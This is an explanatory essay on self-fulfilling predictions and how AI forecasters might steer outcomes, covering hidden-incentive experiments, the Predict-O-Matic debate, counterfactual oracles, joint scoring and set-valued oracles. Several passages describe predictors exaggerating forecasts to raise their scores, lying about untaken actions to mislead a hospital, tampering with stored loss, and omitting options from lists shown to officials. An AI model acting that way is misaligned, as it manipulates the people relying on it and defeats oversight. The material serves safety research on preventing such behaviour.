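Nechepurenko's *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a price is more likely to coordinate people if it is public, credible and lasting. On the prediction market Polymarket, the price of a Trump victory rose by about 11 points after the June 2024 presidential debate, and by about as much after the assassination attempt in July. Four hours later, only 2 points of the debate rise remained, but all of the July rise did. Nechepurenko predicts that the July rise had more effect on donors and journalists, but doesn't measure their behaviour, and accepts that there is no universal self-fulfilling mechanism.

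On the prediction site Manifold, many people open markets on their own goals, such as finishing a draft by Friday. They can see the price, trade on it and decide whether to do the work, so a forecast of success could encourage them to succeed. But *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that these markets overestimate how often people achieve their goals, so any encouragement is too weak to make the forecasts accurate.

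## Whether a trained predictor steers outcomes or only follows them

On the bank-run map, a newspaper that keeps refitting its forecast to the latest outcomes ends at 10% or 90%, while one that maximises its quadratic score announces 100%. Both have the same scoring rule, but the first only follows outcomes, while the second steers them by choosing its forecast partly for the outcome it will bring about. If the forecaster is a machine learning system, its training determines whether it steers or follows.

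A predictor that only follows outcomes may still model its influence on them. For example, it could represent how each possible forecast would affect a bank run, and use that information only to find a forecast that will be accurate.

### Why ordinary training should produce a follower

If a developer trains the newspaper's system on records of past banks, its forecasts can't affect runs that have already happened, so learning to influence depositors would not improve its score. Treutlein and Hudson infer that such a system may learn to model the world well and report what it expects, without learning to choose forecasts for their effects.

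Training on live outcomes gives the system some influence over them, but ordinary gradient steps include a stop-gradient, which treats the outcome as fixed and so ignores that influence. For example, if the newspaper announces a 95% chance of a run, the actual chance is 92.8%, so training lowers the forecast on average, even though announcing 100% would score higher.

A system might also gain by using one forecast to make a later question easier. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued in the 2019 post *Partial Agency* that gradient training works against this too. Suppose a neural network gives a slightly worse answer to one question because it will make the next question easy. Training weakens the parts that produced the worse answer. When the network gets the next question right, training strengthens the parts that produced the right answer, which may be different parts. If they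 are, the worse answer earns no reward, and the network tends to stop giving it. The strategy could survive if the same parts produced both answers, but Demski thinks this would be fragile. Reinforcement learning is different because it credits earlier actions with later rewards.

Demski called these intuitions rough and asked whether anyone could formalise them. In the comments, Wei Dai objected that a network might learn to pursue a low recorded loss as a goal and, once capable enough, tamper with the computer memory that stores the loss. Another commenter thought training was more likely to produce simpler goals.

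### Methods that remove the stop-gradient

Reinforcement learning often uses policy gradients, which treat a forecast as an action. The forecaster draws its announcement p from a probability distribution π with adjustable parameters w. After the outcome y, it changes w in proportion to

S(p, y) × ∇ ln π(p),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to w. This makes announcements more likely the better they scored. On average, the change follows the gradient of the expected value of S(p, f(p)), with no stop-gradient, because the score after each announcement already includes the effect of that announcement on the outcome. If the newspaper sometimes announces 90% and sometimes 100%, it learns to announce 100% more often, because that scores better under the quadratic rule.

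Treutlein and Hudson note that the same thing happens if the forecaster learns a Q-function, which here estimates the average score for each possible announcement. With enough random trials, the estimates approach S(p, f(p)), and the forecaster picks the announcement with the highest estimate.

Choosing among finished models can have this effect even if each model learned by ordinary gradients. Suppose a developer runs many forecasting systems, each with its own banks and readers, and keeps the one with the best accumulated score. Systems that happen to exaggerate towards panic will tend to be kept, but their advantage is small compared with luck. Two systems, one publishing forecasts of 100% and the other 90%, would each need about 340 banks before the expected gap between their average scores was twice its standard error.

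*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) includes this kind of selection among four ways a predictor could come to steer without anyone deliberately training it to. Economic competition can also select for steering, because a company whose forecasts make events more predictable will have a better record to show customers. Developers might also create powerful models by some process other than gradient updates, in which case the argument that a trained predictor only follows outcomes would not apply.

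Another of Hudson's pathways is search. A model may have learned to consider several forecasts, estimate how each would score, and output the best one. On records of past banks, this search gives the same answers as honest reporting. Once the newspaper publishes the forecasts, the model will steer outcomes if its estimates include the forecasts' effects on readers.

The remaining way a predictor could come to steer outcomes is through how it generalises from historical data to a setting where its forecasts matter. Hudson and Treutlein point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that historical data does not determine how a model will behave there. The rules "report the chance of a run", "report whatever will score best" and "report the chance of a run if nobody sees this forecast" all produce the same forecasts on old records, so a low loss on those records is no evidence against steering.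 They think training is unlikely by default to produce a predictor that ignores all its effects, but may well produce one that ignores how each forecast affects later ones.

### An experiment on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* whether changing only the training method could make a learner exploit its influence. They call an incentive hidden if acting on it would improve performance but the learner behaves as if the incentive did not exist.

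In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers in every round and is scored by the squared error of each prediction. Both numbers have a mean of zero, so predicting zero for both minimizes the expected error in the current round. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. This adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and removes the variance of the first number from the next round's error, so it reduces the total error in the long run if that variance is above 0.25.

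Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost always predicted honestly. Krueger and colleagues then kept the same loss function but added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth. In large populations, the learners often gave up accuracy on the second number to make the first predictable.

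The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next round's reward by 1. A program that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −1/2. The researchers set the programs to maximise only the current reward. With policy gradients alone, the programs almost always learned to defect. Population-based training often led them to cooperate, especially when populations were large and selection was frequent.

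Cooperation spread even when selection took place after every round. A program that cooperates with probability c averages (c − 1)/2 per round, so frequent cooperators tend to score higher in any one round, because they probably cooperated in the round before. Q-learning had a similar problem without any selection among programs. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It usually recorded a reward of −1/2 for defecting while it was mostly defecting, and 0 for cooperating while it was mostly cooperating, so its estimates for the two actions stayed close together.

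Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that predicts which type of article a user will click. Users become more interested in whatever topic the recommender puts at the top, and those who dislike the top article use the service less. Over 20 runs, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Higher accuracy alone might cause these changes, so the researchers compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those with population-based training caused more change than the ordinary ones above 60% accuracy, and less below it.

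These experiments are good evidence that the training method matters, but they are not good evidence of how often large models steer outcomes. The learners were tiny, and the researchers built a way to influence outcomes into each environment. The first two tests also reward the learner for influencing the next round, whereas the newspaper can gain by influencing the event it is forecasting.

### The Predict-O-Matic debate

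Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine designed to predict as accurately as possible. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* lists self-fulfilling prophecies and a push towards a more predictable world among the story's concerns. The story also describes the opposite danger, that parts of the machine could benefit from making the world less predictable. In a market that pays traders for improving on the current forecast, a trader can profit by secretly causing an event that nobody expected.

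John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. A learning algorithm treats data about itself like any other data, and it can't use a prediction as an input while still working that prediction out. Maxwell compares it with a stock analyst who thinks a share will still be overpriced next month, then realises that publishing this opinion would bring the price down. The analyst can look for a forecast that will remain true after publication, but ordinary prediction doesn't include this extra step.

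In the comments, Evan Hubinger argued that training would tend to add self-knowledge. A model that needs to predict its own behaviour would otherwise have to store its prediction method twice, once to make predictions and once to describe itself, and training favours simpler models. Maxwell answered that a model doesn't automatically recognise its own workings as part of the world. Even if Hubinger is right, self-knowledge alone wouldn't make a model steer outcomes, because the model could use it only to predict accurately.

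Lukas Finnveden thought he and Maxwell disagreed on another point because they had different types of training in mind. Maxwell was thinking of training on a fixed set of past questions and answers, while Finnveden was thinking of a machine that makes live predictions and learns from what happens next. With live predictions, models that find self-fulfilling predictions would have an advantage because their predictions come true.

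Demski added that a machine can drift to a fixed point without searching for one. For example, someone might repeatedly ask the machine what they will do next, and often do what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its predictions become even more influential.

Vanessa Kosoy gave a simple model of such drift. A machine predicts either A or B. If it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it predicts B, B always happens. The machine estimates how often each outcome occurs, without modelling any effect of its predictions, and draws its next prediction at random with those probabilities. In the long run it predicts B every time, which is also the prediction that maximises its score. If the machine gives all past outcomes equal weight, however, the drift is extremely slow, and halving the share of A takes about 10³⁰ times as much data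 as it already has. If it instead refits to a large new batch of outcomes each round, halving takes about 69 rounds.

Maxwell gave the prize to a commenter called Bunthut, who described a machine with only a crude belief about itself, such as that the box on the desk always makes the self-fulfilling prediction that leads to the most paperclips. When the machine is asked about something its answer affects, it uses this belief to work out what the box will predict. That prediction is self-fulfilling, so the machine gives it as its answer, which makes the belief true.

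In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell accepted that a machine could reach fixed points without being self-aware. It might only treat some other forecaster as always right. Suppose it predicts the future by writing many possible stories and discarding the implausible ones. It discards stories in which that forecaster predicts calm and a run follows, or predicts a run and none happens, which leaves only stories with self-fulfilling forecasts. Repeated use can have the same effect if people keep asking the same question and the machine takes account of their reaction to its last answer.

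These are ways to arrive at accurate self-fulfilling forecasts, so most of them involve predictors that only follow outcomes. Bunthut's machine comes closest to steering outcomes, but its preference for paperclips comes from a belief about itself, not from the scoring rule.

### Causal and evidential forecasters

If a forecaster reasons about what to announce, its choice also depends on its decision theory. A forecaster that follows evidential decision theory evaluates each announcement by the score it should expect after learning that it has chosen that announcement. For the newspaper, that score is S(p, f(p)) for an announcement of p, so an evidential forecaster steers the outcome. Under the quadratic rule, it announces 100%.

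A causal forecaster can settle on a fixed point instead if, as in the oracle game, it believes that its announcement is correlated with the chance of a run but doesn't cause it. If it is inclined to announce 95%, it infers that the chance is 92.8%. Because it believes its announcement won't change that chance, its best forecast is 92.8%. But if it is inclined to announce 92.8%, it infers a chance of 91.6%, and so on down to 90%, where it has no reason to change its forecast. Philosophers call such a choice ratifiable, because it still looks best to someone who knows they are about to make it. All three fixed points of the map are ratifiable.

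This reasoning depends on the false belief that the announcement doesn't cause runs. A causal forecaster that understood its effect on depositors would take that effect into account and also announce 100%. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* therefore requires a "lonely" causal decision theory, under which the forecaster also ignores its influence on other people.

Treutlein and Hudson connect fixed points with a causal theory that the philosopher Hilary Greaves discussed in 2013, in work on what to believe when beliefs affect the facts. In one of Greaves's cases, Emily can see a child in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1/2, and her expected total score under the quadratic rule is −2.5. If she is certain that the child is not there, all ten will come out.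 She then loses 1 point for being wrong about the first child but can predict the other ten perfectly, for a total of −1.

Emily's belief causes the children's behaviour, so a causal theory that counts all the belief's effects recommends the false belief, as an evidential theory does, though most people would call that belief irrational. Greaves concluded that a version of causal theory handles most puzzles of this kind well, but that in some cases no such theory matches our intuitions. Krueger and colleagues' first test has the same structure as Emily's case, because the learner accepts an error on one number to make another predictable.

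Their prisoner's dilemma better distinguishes causal from evidential decision theory. Cooperating now can't cause a program to have cooperated in the last round, but it is evidence that the program did. Q-learners that cooperated while maximising only their current reward therefore acted as an evidential reasoner would, without reasoning that way.

### How to tell a steering predictor from a following one

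As the bank-run example showed, an accurate record doesn't rule out steering. Nor is a predictor necessarily steering if its forecast changes when it is given information that people will see it, because a predictor that only follows outcomes must also account for its influence to stay accurate. Better tests use situations in which experimenters control how people react and the two kinds of predictor behave differently.

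Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A predictor that learns by gradient descent keeps moving back and forth across 70%. With small steps under the quadratic scoring rule, about 71% of these patients go without extra care and about 70% of the whole group die, so its predictions are right on average. A predictor that maximises its score announces exactly 70%, which is too low, because none of these patients then gets extra care and 90% die.

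The next table adds two tests based on earlier examples, also under the quadratic rule.

| Situation | Follower | Steerer |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast of p makes a borrower default with probability 0.2 + 0.5p | Announces 40%, and 40% default | Announces 0%, and 20% default |
| Intensive care unit | Announces about 70%, and 70% die | Announces 70%, and 90% die |
| Bank-run map with a bonus of 1 for each bank that has no run | Still ends at 10% or 90%, depending on where it starts | Switches from 100% to about 2% |

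The bonus test is useful because the bonus does not depend on the forecast, so it drops out of the stop-gradient calculation and leaves a follower's training unchanged. If a forecaster's training accounts for its influence on outcomes, the bonus rewards forecasts that keep banks safe. Experimenters would have to add the bonus during training, since a model that has already learned to search for high scores under the old rule may not respond to a new one. The borrower and hospital tests are more suitable for a finished model.

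## Designs that remove the forecaster's choice

Tests like these can show that a forecaster steers outcomes, but they don't prevent it from doing so. A stop-gradient removes the reward for steering, and a tuned scoring rule can keep forecasts nearly accurate, but the forecaster's starting point or its stake in the outcome still determines whether calm or panic follows. Several proposals take this choice away from the forecaster, so something else must determine the outcome.

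### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a counterfactual oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. The oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, and it is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. A random draw selects a small share of the answers to hide. Once the outcome is known, an automatic process grades each hidden answer with a proper scoring rule.

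A hidden answer can't change the outcome, so the system scores best by reporting the true probability given that its answer stays hidden. If a run has a 30% chance when the newspaper publishes nothing, the system reports 30%, even though 30% isn't a fixed point of the bank-run map.

Any positive chance of hiding the answer creates this incentive, but the system learns only from the hidden cases. Estimating a 30% chance with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 84 hidden cases. A newspaper that hides one forecast in 100 would need about 8,400 banks to get that many. Hiding a tenth of its forecasts would reduce that to 840 but leave many more readers without a forecast. Depositors who are used to seeing a forecast may also worry when none appears, so the hidden cases may not show how they would behave if forecasts didn't exist.

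*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a design in which users always get an answer. The system plans using a model of the world in which nobody reads that answer, so the answer's quality depends on how well the model represents a situation that never occurs.

The forecast becomes inaccurate once people use it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If investors saw it, a company earned 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted profit. For a company that would have earned 6 with the prediction hidden, the network learned to predict 6, and the company earned 7.8 when investors saw that prediction. The only accurate public forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero only on hidden predictions.

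On the bank-run map, the counterfactual forecast is only slightly inaccurate once published. A published forecast of 30% leads to a run 24.6% of the time, and the gap is never larger than these 5.4 percentage points when the chance of a run without a forecast is between 10% and 90%. The gap is much larger in the deposit guarantee example, where the counterfactual forecast of 70% prompts the guarantee and cuts the chance of a run to 20%. That forecast is inaccurate but still useful as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the same point about forecasts of risks, which people usually hope to prove wrong.

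The design fails if people replace a hidden answer with another forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid putting the same question to a second system when the first one's answer is hidden. Hudson and Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect users to be tempted to do so anyway, perhaps by rephrasing the question. They also describe two companies whose counterfactual oracles forecast the same prices, each ignoring its own influence but allowing for the other's. If two newspapers forecast this way for the bank, each would announce f of the other's forecast. Their forecasts would agree only at the fixed points of 10%, 60% or 90%, and the problem of choosing among these would return.

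One possible remedy is for the system to forecast what would happen if a simpler forecaster, which always gives the same figure, took its place. If this stand-in always announced 50%, the system would forecast a 47.6% chance of a run. Whoever specifies the stand-in therefore influences the forecast. In the original design, that influence comes from whatever shapes depositors' behaviour when they see no forecast, such as other news or memories of the last crisis.

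### Forecasters scored against each other

Hudson starts from conditional forecasts. The intensive care unit in the previous section could ask for the risk of death with extra care (truly 20%) and without it (90%), then choose the action with the lower risk. As with the deposit guarantee, a forecaster can gain by lying about the action not taken. If the forecaster is honest, the unit gives the extra care and the forecaster scores −0.16 on average under the quadratic rule. If it claims that the risk with extra care is 95%, the unit withholds the care, and the forecaster's accurate figure of 90% earns a better average score of −0.09.

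Hudson's joint scoring rule removes this gain by comparing forecasters. Forecaster i receives

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − the average of s(pⱼ, q) over the other forecasters j,

where p is each forecaster's figure for the action taken, q is the true probability, and s is a symmetric, strictly proper score. With two accurate forecasters, withholding care would raise both ordinary scores by 0.07, so the difference between them would stay at zero.

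The hospital must also respond correctly when the forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main version, it considers only the most favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. Suppose both forecasters claim that 95% would die with extra care. If either switches to the honest 20%, the hospital gives the care and that forecaster outscores the other by 0.56. If one instead claims that nobody would die without extra care, the hospital withholds it, and a rival who honestly said 90% wins by 0.81.

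Hudson proved that honesty is an equilibrium when two or more forecasters are paid by a zero-sum scoring rule. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action they would choose if they knew the true probabilities, and the forecasts for that action are accurate. Any symmetric scoring rule with this guarantee must have the same form. The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and reach an equilibrium, and that the decision maker follows the decision rule even when forecasts conflict.

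A decision maker who does not want to ignore the less favourable forecasts can average the forecasts instead. This works with two forecasters if the decision maker's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. Hudson shows that with three or more forecasters, all of them may understate how good the best action is while none can change the decision alone. The actions also need precise descriptions. If "extra care" covers several treatments, the forecasts can still influence which one a doctor chooses. A precise list may be very long, but Hudson proves that repeatedly halving it preserves the incentives, so 1,000 actions need only about 10 comparisons.

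Hudson tested the method in a simulated environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. The training was designed to let the forecaster learn from its influence on the decision. A forecaster trained alone became very accurate about the chosen action, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's payoff stopped improving. With joint scoring, both kinds of accuracy improved and the payoff kept rising.

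A second experiment began with forecasters that had already learned to steer. Scoring a forecaster jointly with an exact copy of itself reduced the steering about as well as a stop-gradient did. Jointly scoring two slightly different versions of the same network reduced it faster and further. These environments were tiny, and Hudson acknowledges that a model might learn to avoid steering only in situations like those in its training, but thinks this would be an unnatural way to generalise.

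In these designs, the decision maker selects the outcome. A decision maker who can state their preferences numerically may need only one forecaster. Boeken and colleagues show that rewarding the forecaster with the decision maker's own payoff plus a small bonus for accuracy is enough. If a hospital values survival at 1 and death at 0, extra care is worth 0.8 on average and no extra care 0.1. A bonus between 0 and 0.6 can't make up the 0.7 difference, so the forecaster has no reason to mislead the hospital. Hudson's rule is meant for cases where the preferences are too hard to write down in advance.

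In a bank run, thousands of depositors respond to the forecast, so there is no single decision maker. Joint scoring still has an effect if two newspapers publish ordinary forecasts and readers respond to the average. Suppose each newspaper earns its quadratic score minus the other's. If both announce 90%, one can switch to 0%, which lowers the average to 45% and the chance of a run to 41.5%. The newspaper that switched is now closer to the truth, so it earns a positive amount. If both announce 10%, neither can gain by switching, because even announcing 100% raises the average only to 55%, which is below the boundary at 60%. The only equilibrium is for both to announce 10%.

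In the investment game, the same arrangement selects the risk-dominant outcome because one newspaper can always move the average from 0 or 1 to 1/2, which is on the risk-dominant side of the boundary. But this requires each newspaper to have half the influence. With three equally influential newspapers, all three fixed points of the bank-run map are equilibria again.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

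Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, accepts that forecasts influence outcomes, since people consult them in order to act on them. Heitzig objects to counterfactual forecasts because anyone reading one knows its premise is false. The paper aims to remove only the choice among fixed points, by having the forecaster publish a set of probabilities (a credal set) instead of a single probability.

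The chance of a run is f(C) after readers see the set C, and f(∅) if the forecaster publishes nothing. Requiring only that f(C) lie in C would still leave the forecaster a choice. The set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both meet this requirement, and neither contains the other.

Heitzig's stronger requirement covers readers who act on only part of the reported set C. Let F(C) be the set of chances f(C′) for every subset C′ of C, including the empty set, together with any limits of these chances. The forecaster must report a set for which F(C) = C. The report then contains the chance that results from whichever part readers act on, and every probability in the report is one that readers could bring about or approach in this way.

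F preserves order. If C is contained in D, every subset of C is also a subset of D, so F(C) is contained in F(D). The closed sets of probabilities (those that include their own limits) form a complete lattice, meaning that any collection of them has a largest closed set contained in them all and a smallest closed set containing them all. Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski proved that an order-preserving map on such a lattice has a smallest fixed point, contained in every other. The forecaster reports that set, so f alone determines the report. Every fixed point contains f(∅), so the report is never empty. If the forecast has no influence, the report is a single probability.

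For a single event, Heitzig suggests reporting only intervals. Suppose f is continuous and rises with the forecast, and a range never provokes a reaction outside the range of reactions to its individual figures. The report then runs from the chance without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated retraining would reach from there. If the chance without a forecast is 30%, retraining gives 24.6%, 19.5%, 15.5% and so on towards 10%, so the newspaper reports 10% to 30%. (The bank-run map falls very slightly for forecasts below 0.7%, but this doesn't affect the examples in the table.)

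| Chance of a run with no forecast | Reported range | Possible chance after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% to 10% | 8.5% to 10% |
| 30% | 10% to 30% | 10% to 24.6% |
| 59% | 10% to 59% | 10% to 58.8% |
| 61% | 61% to 90% | 61.2% to 90% |
| 95% | 90% to 95% | 90% to 92.8% |

The report is informative when the chance without a forecast is already close to a stable fixed point, but much less so near the boundary. A depositor who would withdraw if the chance of a run were above 40% learns little from a range of 10% to 59%. The outcome then depends on whether depositors notice the bottom or the top of the range, so they now do part of the selecting. The newspaper's report is most precise in the most precarious case, at exactly 60%, when it reports only 60%.

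Two nearly identical banks, at 59% and 61%, get reports that don't overlap. A system that misjudged the chance without a forecast by two points, by accident or otherwise, could therefore switch the report from calm to panic. Heitzig's safeguard is to train a network only to predict readers' reactions accurately, and to have a separate procedure search for the set, without feeding its result back into training. But outcomes show only how readers react to the report the newspaper publishes, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate their reactions to the others.

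The assumption about ranges may also fail, since a wide range might itself alarm depositors. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks about a startup's chance of success, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true. Ambiguous reports push the chance towards 40%, which is also the chance with no report. Without the restriction to intervals, the smallest set runs from 10% to about 26%, plus some isolated points between there and 40%, so it excludes the optimistic fixed points at 80% and 90%.

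Heitzig offers a variant that must include every fixed point. It gives a range of 10% to 90% for the startup. The interval version gives the same range for the bank whenever the chance without a forecast is between 10% and 90%. This range favors neither calm nor panic, but it gives a depositor almost no help in deciding whether to withdraw.

### Making only one forecast accurate

Another option is to ask a question that has only one accurate answer. A newspaper could forecast the chance that the bank will fail if 20% of depositors withdraw, and do the same for other percentages. The forecast may affect how many people withdraw, but it needn't affect the bank's chance of failing at a given level of withdrawals. Boeken and colleagues prove that there is exactly one correct set of conditional forecasts when the condition accounts for all of the forecast's influence. A forecaster who knows only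 which variables affect which can't be sure that a correct forecast exists in any other case.

Depositors learn from these forecasts how fragile the bank is, but not what other depositors will do. They still have to coordinate, so private signals, public news and past experience determine the outcome, as before.

If people will always read a system's answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking it questions whose best answer stays the same after the system gives it. "Which company's shares will rise most?" is a poor question if investors will buy whatever the system names. Forecasters can also predict less far ahead. Boeken and colleagues cite a group of Covid-19 forecasters who predicted only the near future, when new public health measures could not yet have much effect.

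A publisher could instead reduce the forecast's influence, for instance by displaying it less prominently. Suppose the chance of a run is wf(p) + (1 − w) × 30%, where w is the weight that depositors give the forecast and 30% is the chance of a run without a forecast. The steepest slope of f is 1.245, so there is only one fixed point when w is below about 0.80. At w = 0.8, the fixed point is 16.9%. If the chance without a forecast were 70% instead, the fixed point would be 78.7%. The publisher can therefore ensure that only one forecast is accurate, but its value depends largely on how depositors would behave without a forecast.

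Damping also makes the forecast less useful to people who want to act on it. It doesn't stop a forecaster that maximises its score from exaggerating, as in the credit example, where only one forecast was accurate. Hardt's method instead damps the forecaster's retraining with a penalty, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that such penalties can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

### Letting people choose

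When several forecasts would each be accurate, people could also choose among them openly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI system into a trained predictor and ordinary program code around it. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset. The consequences of its published forecasts never affect its current training or the choice among trained versions, although developers may include those consequences as ordinary data in a later training run.

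This predictor estimates what would happen if the system published a given forecast, and each forecast has only one correct answer. The surrounding code looks for forecasts that would come true and picks one by "explicit, audited criteria", such as the lowest predicted harm. For the bank, it would find 10%, 60% and 90% and publish 10%, regardless of which figure scored best.

If no accurate forecast exists, Bengio and colleagues suggest publishing one that comes close to minimising the error. In the deposit guarantee example, a forecast just below 50% is off by about 20 percentage points. A forecast of 50% is off by 30 points, but it triggers the guarantee and makes a run much less likely. Minimising the error would therefore leave depositors far worse off, unless the criteria gave priority to preventing harm.

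Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. They argue that both factors should be small. But the bound concerns goals that the predictor might acquire by itself, and doesn't show that people have chosen good criteria for the code. Heitzig proposes a criterion that involves no judgement, the smallest self-consistent set, but notes that this rule gives a set when the code must publish one output.

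In the case of a bank run, almost everyone would choose the forecast of calm. The choice is harder in Hudson and Treutlein's example, where a trusted system can make share prices rise or fall by predicting either. Asking the system for the forecast that is "better" for humanity brings back the problem of specifying human values, which they had hoped to avoid by building a system that only answers questions. If officials choose instead, they need the authority to do so and must answer to the people who lose from their choice. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen argue in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (2025) that systems that steer outcomes create new responsibilities for developers, deployers, regulators and policy-makers.

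The officials also depend on whoever draws up the list. They can check a listed forecast by publishing it for many banks and counting the runs, but this won't reveal a forecast that the list omits. If a system left out the 10% forecast, the officials would choose between 60% and 90%, and whichever they picked would match the share of banks that then had runs.
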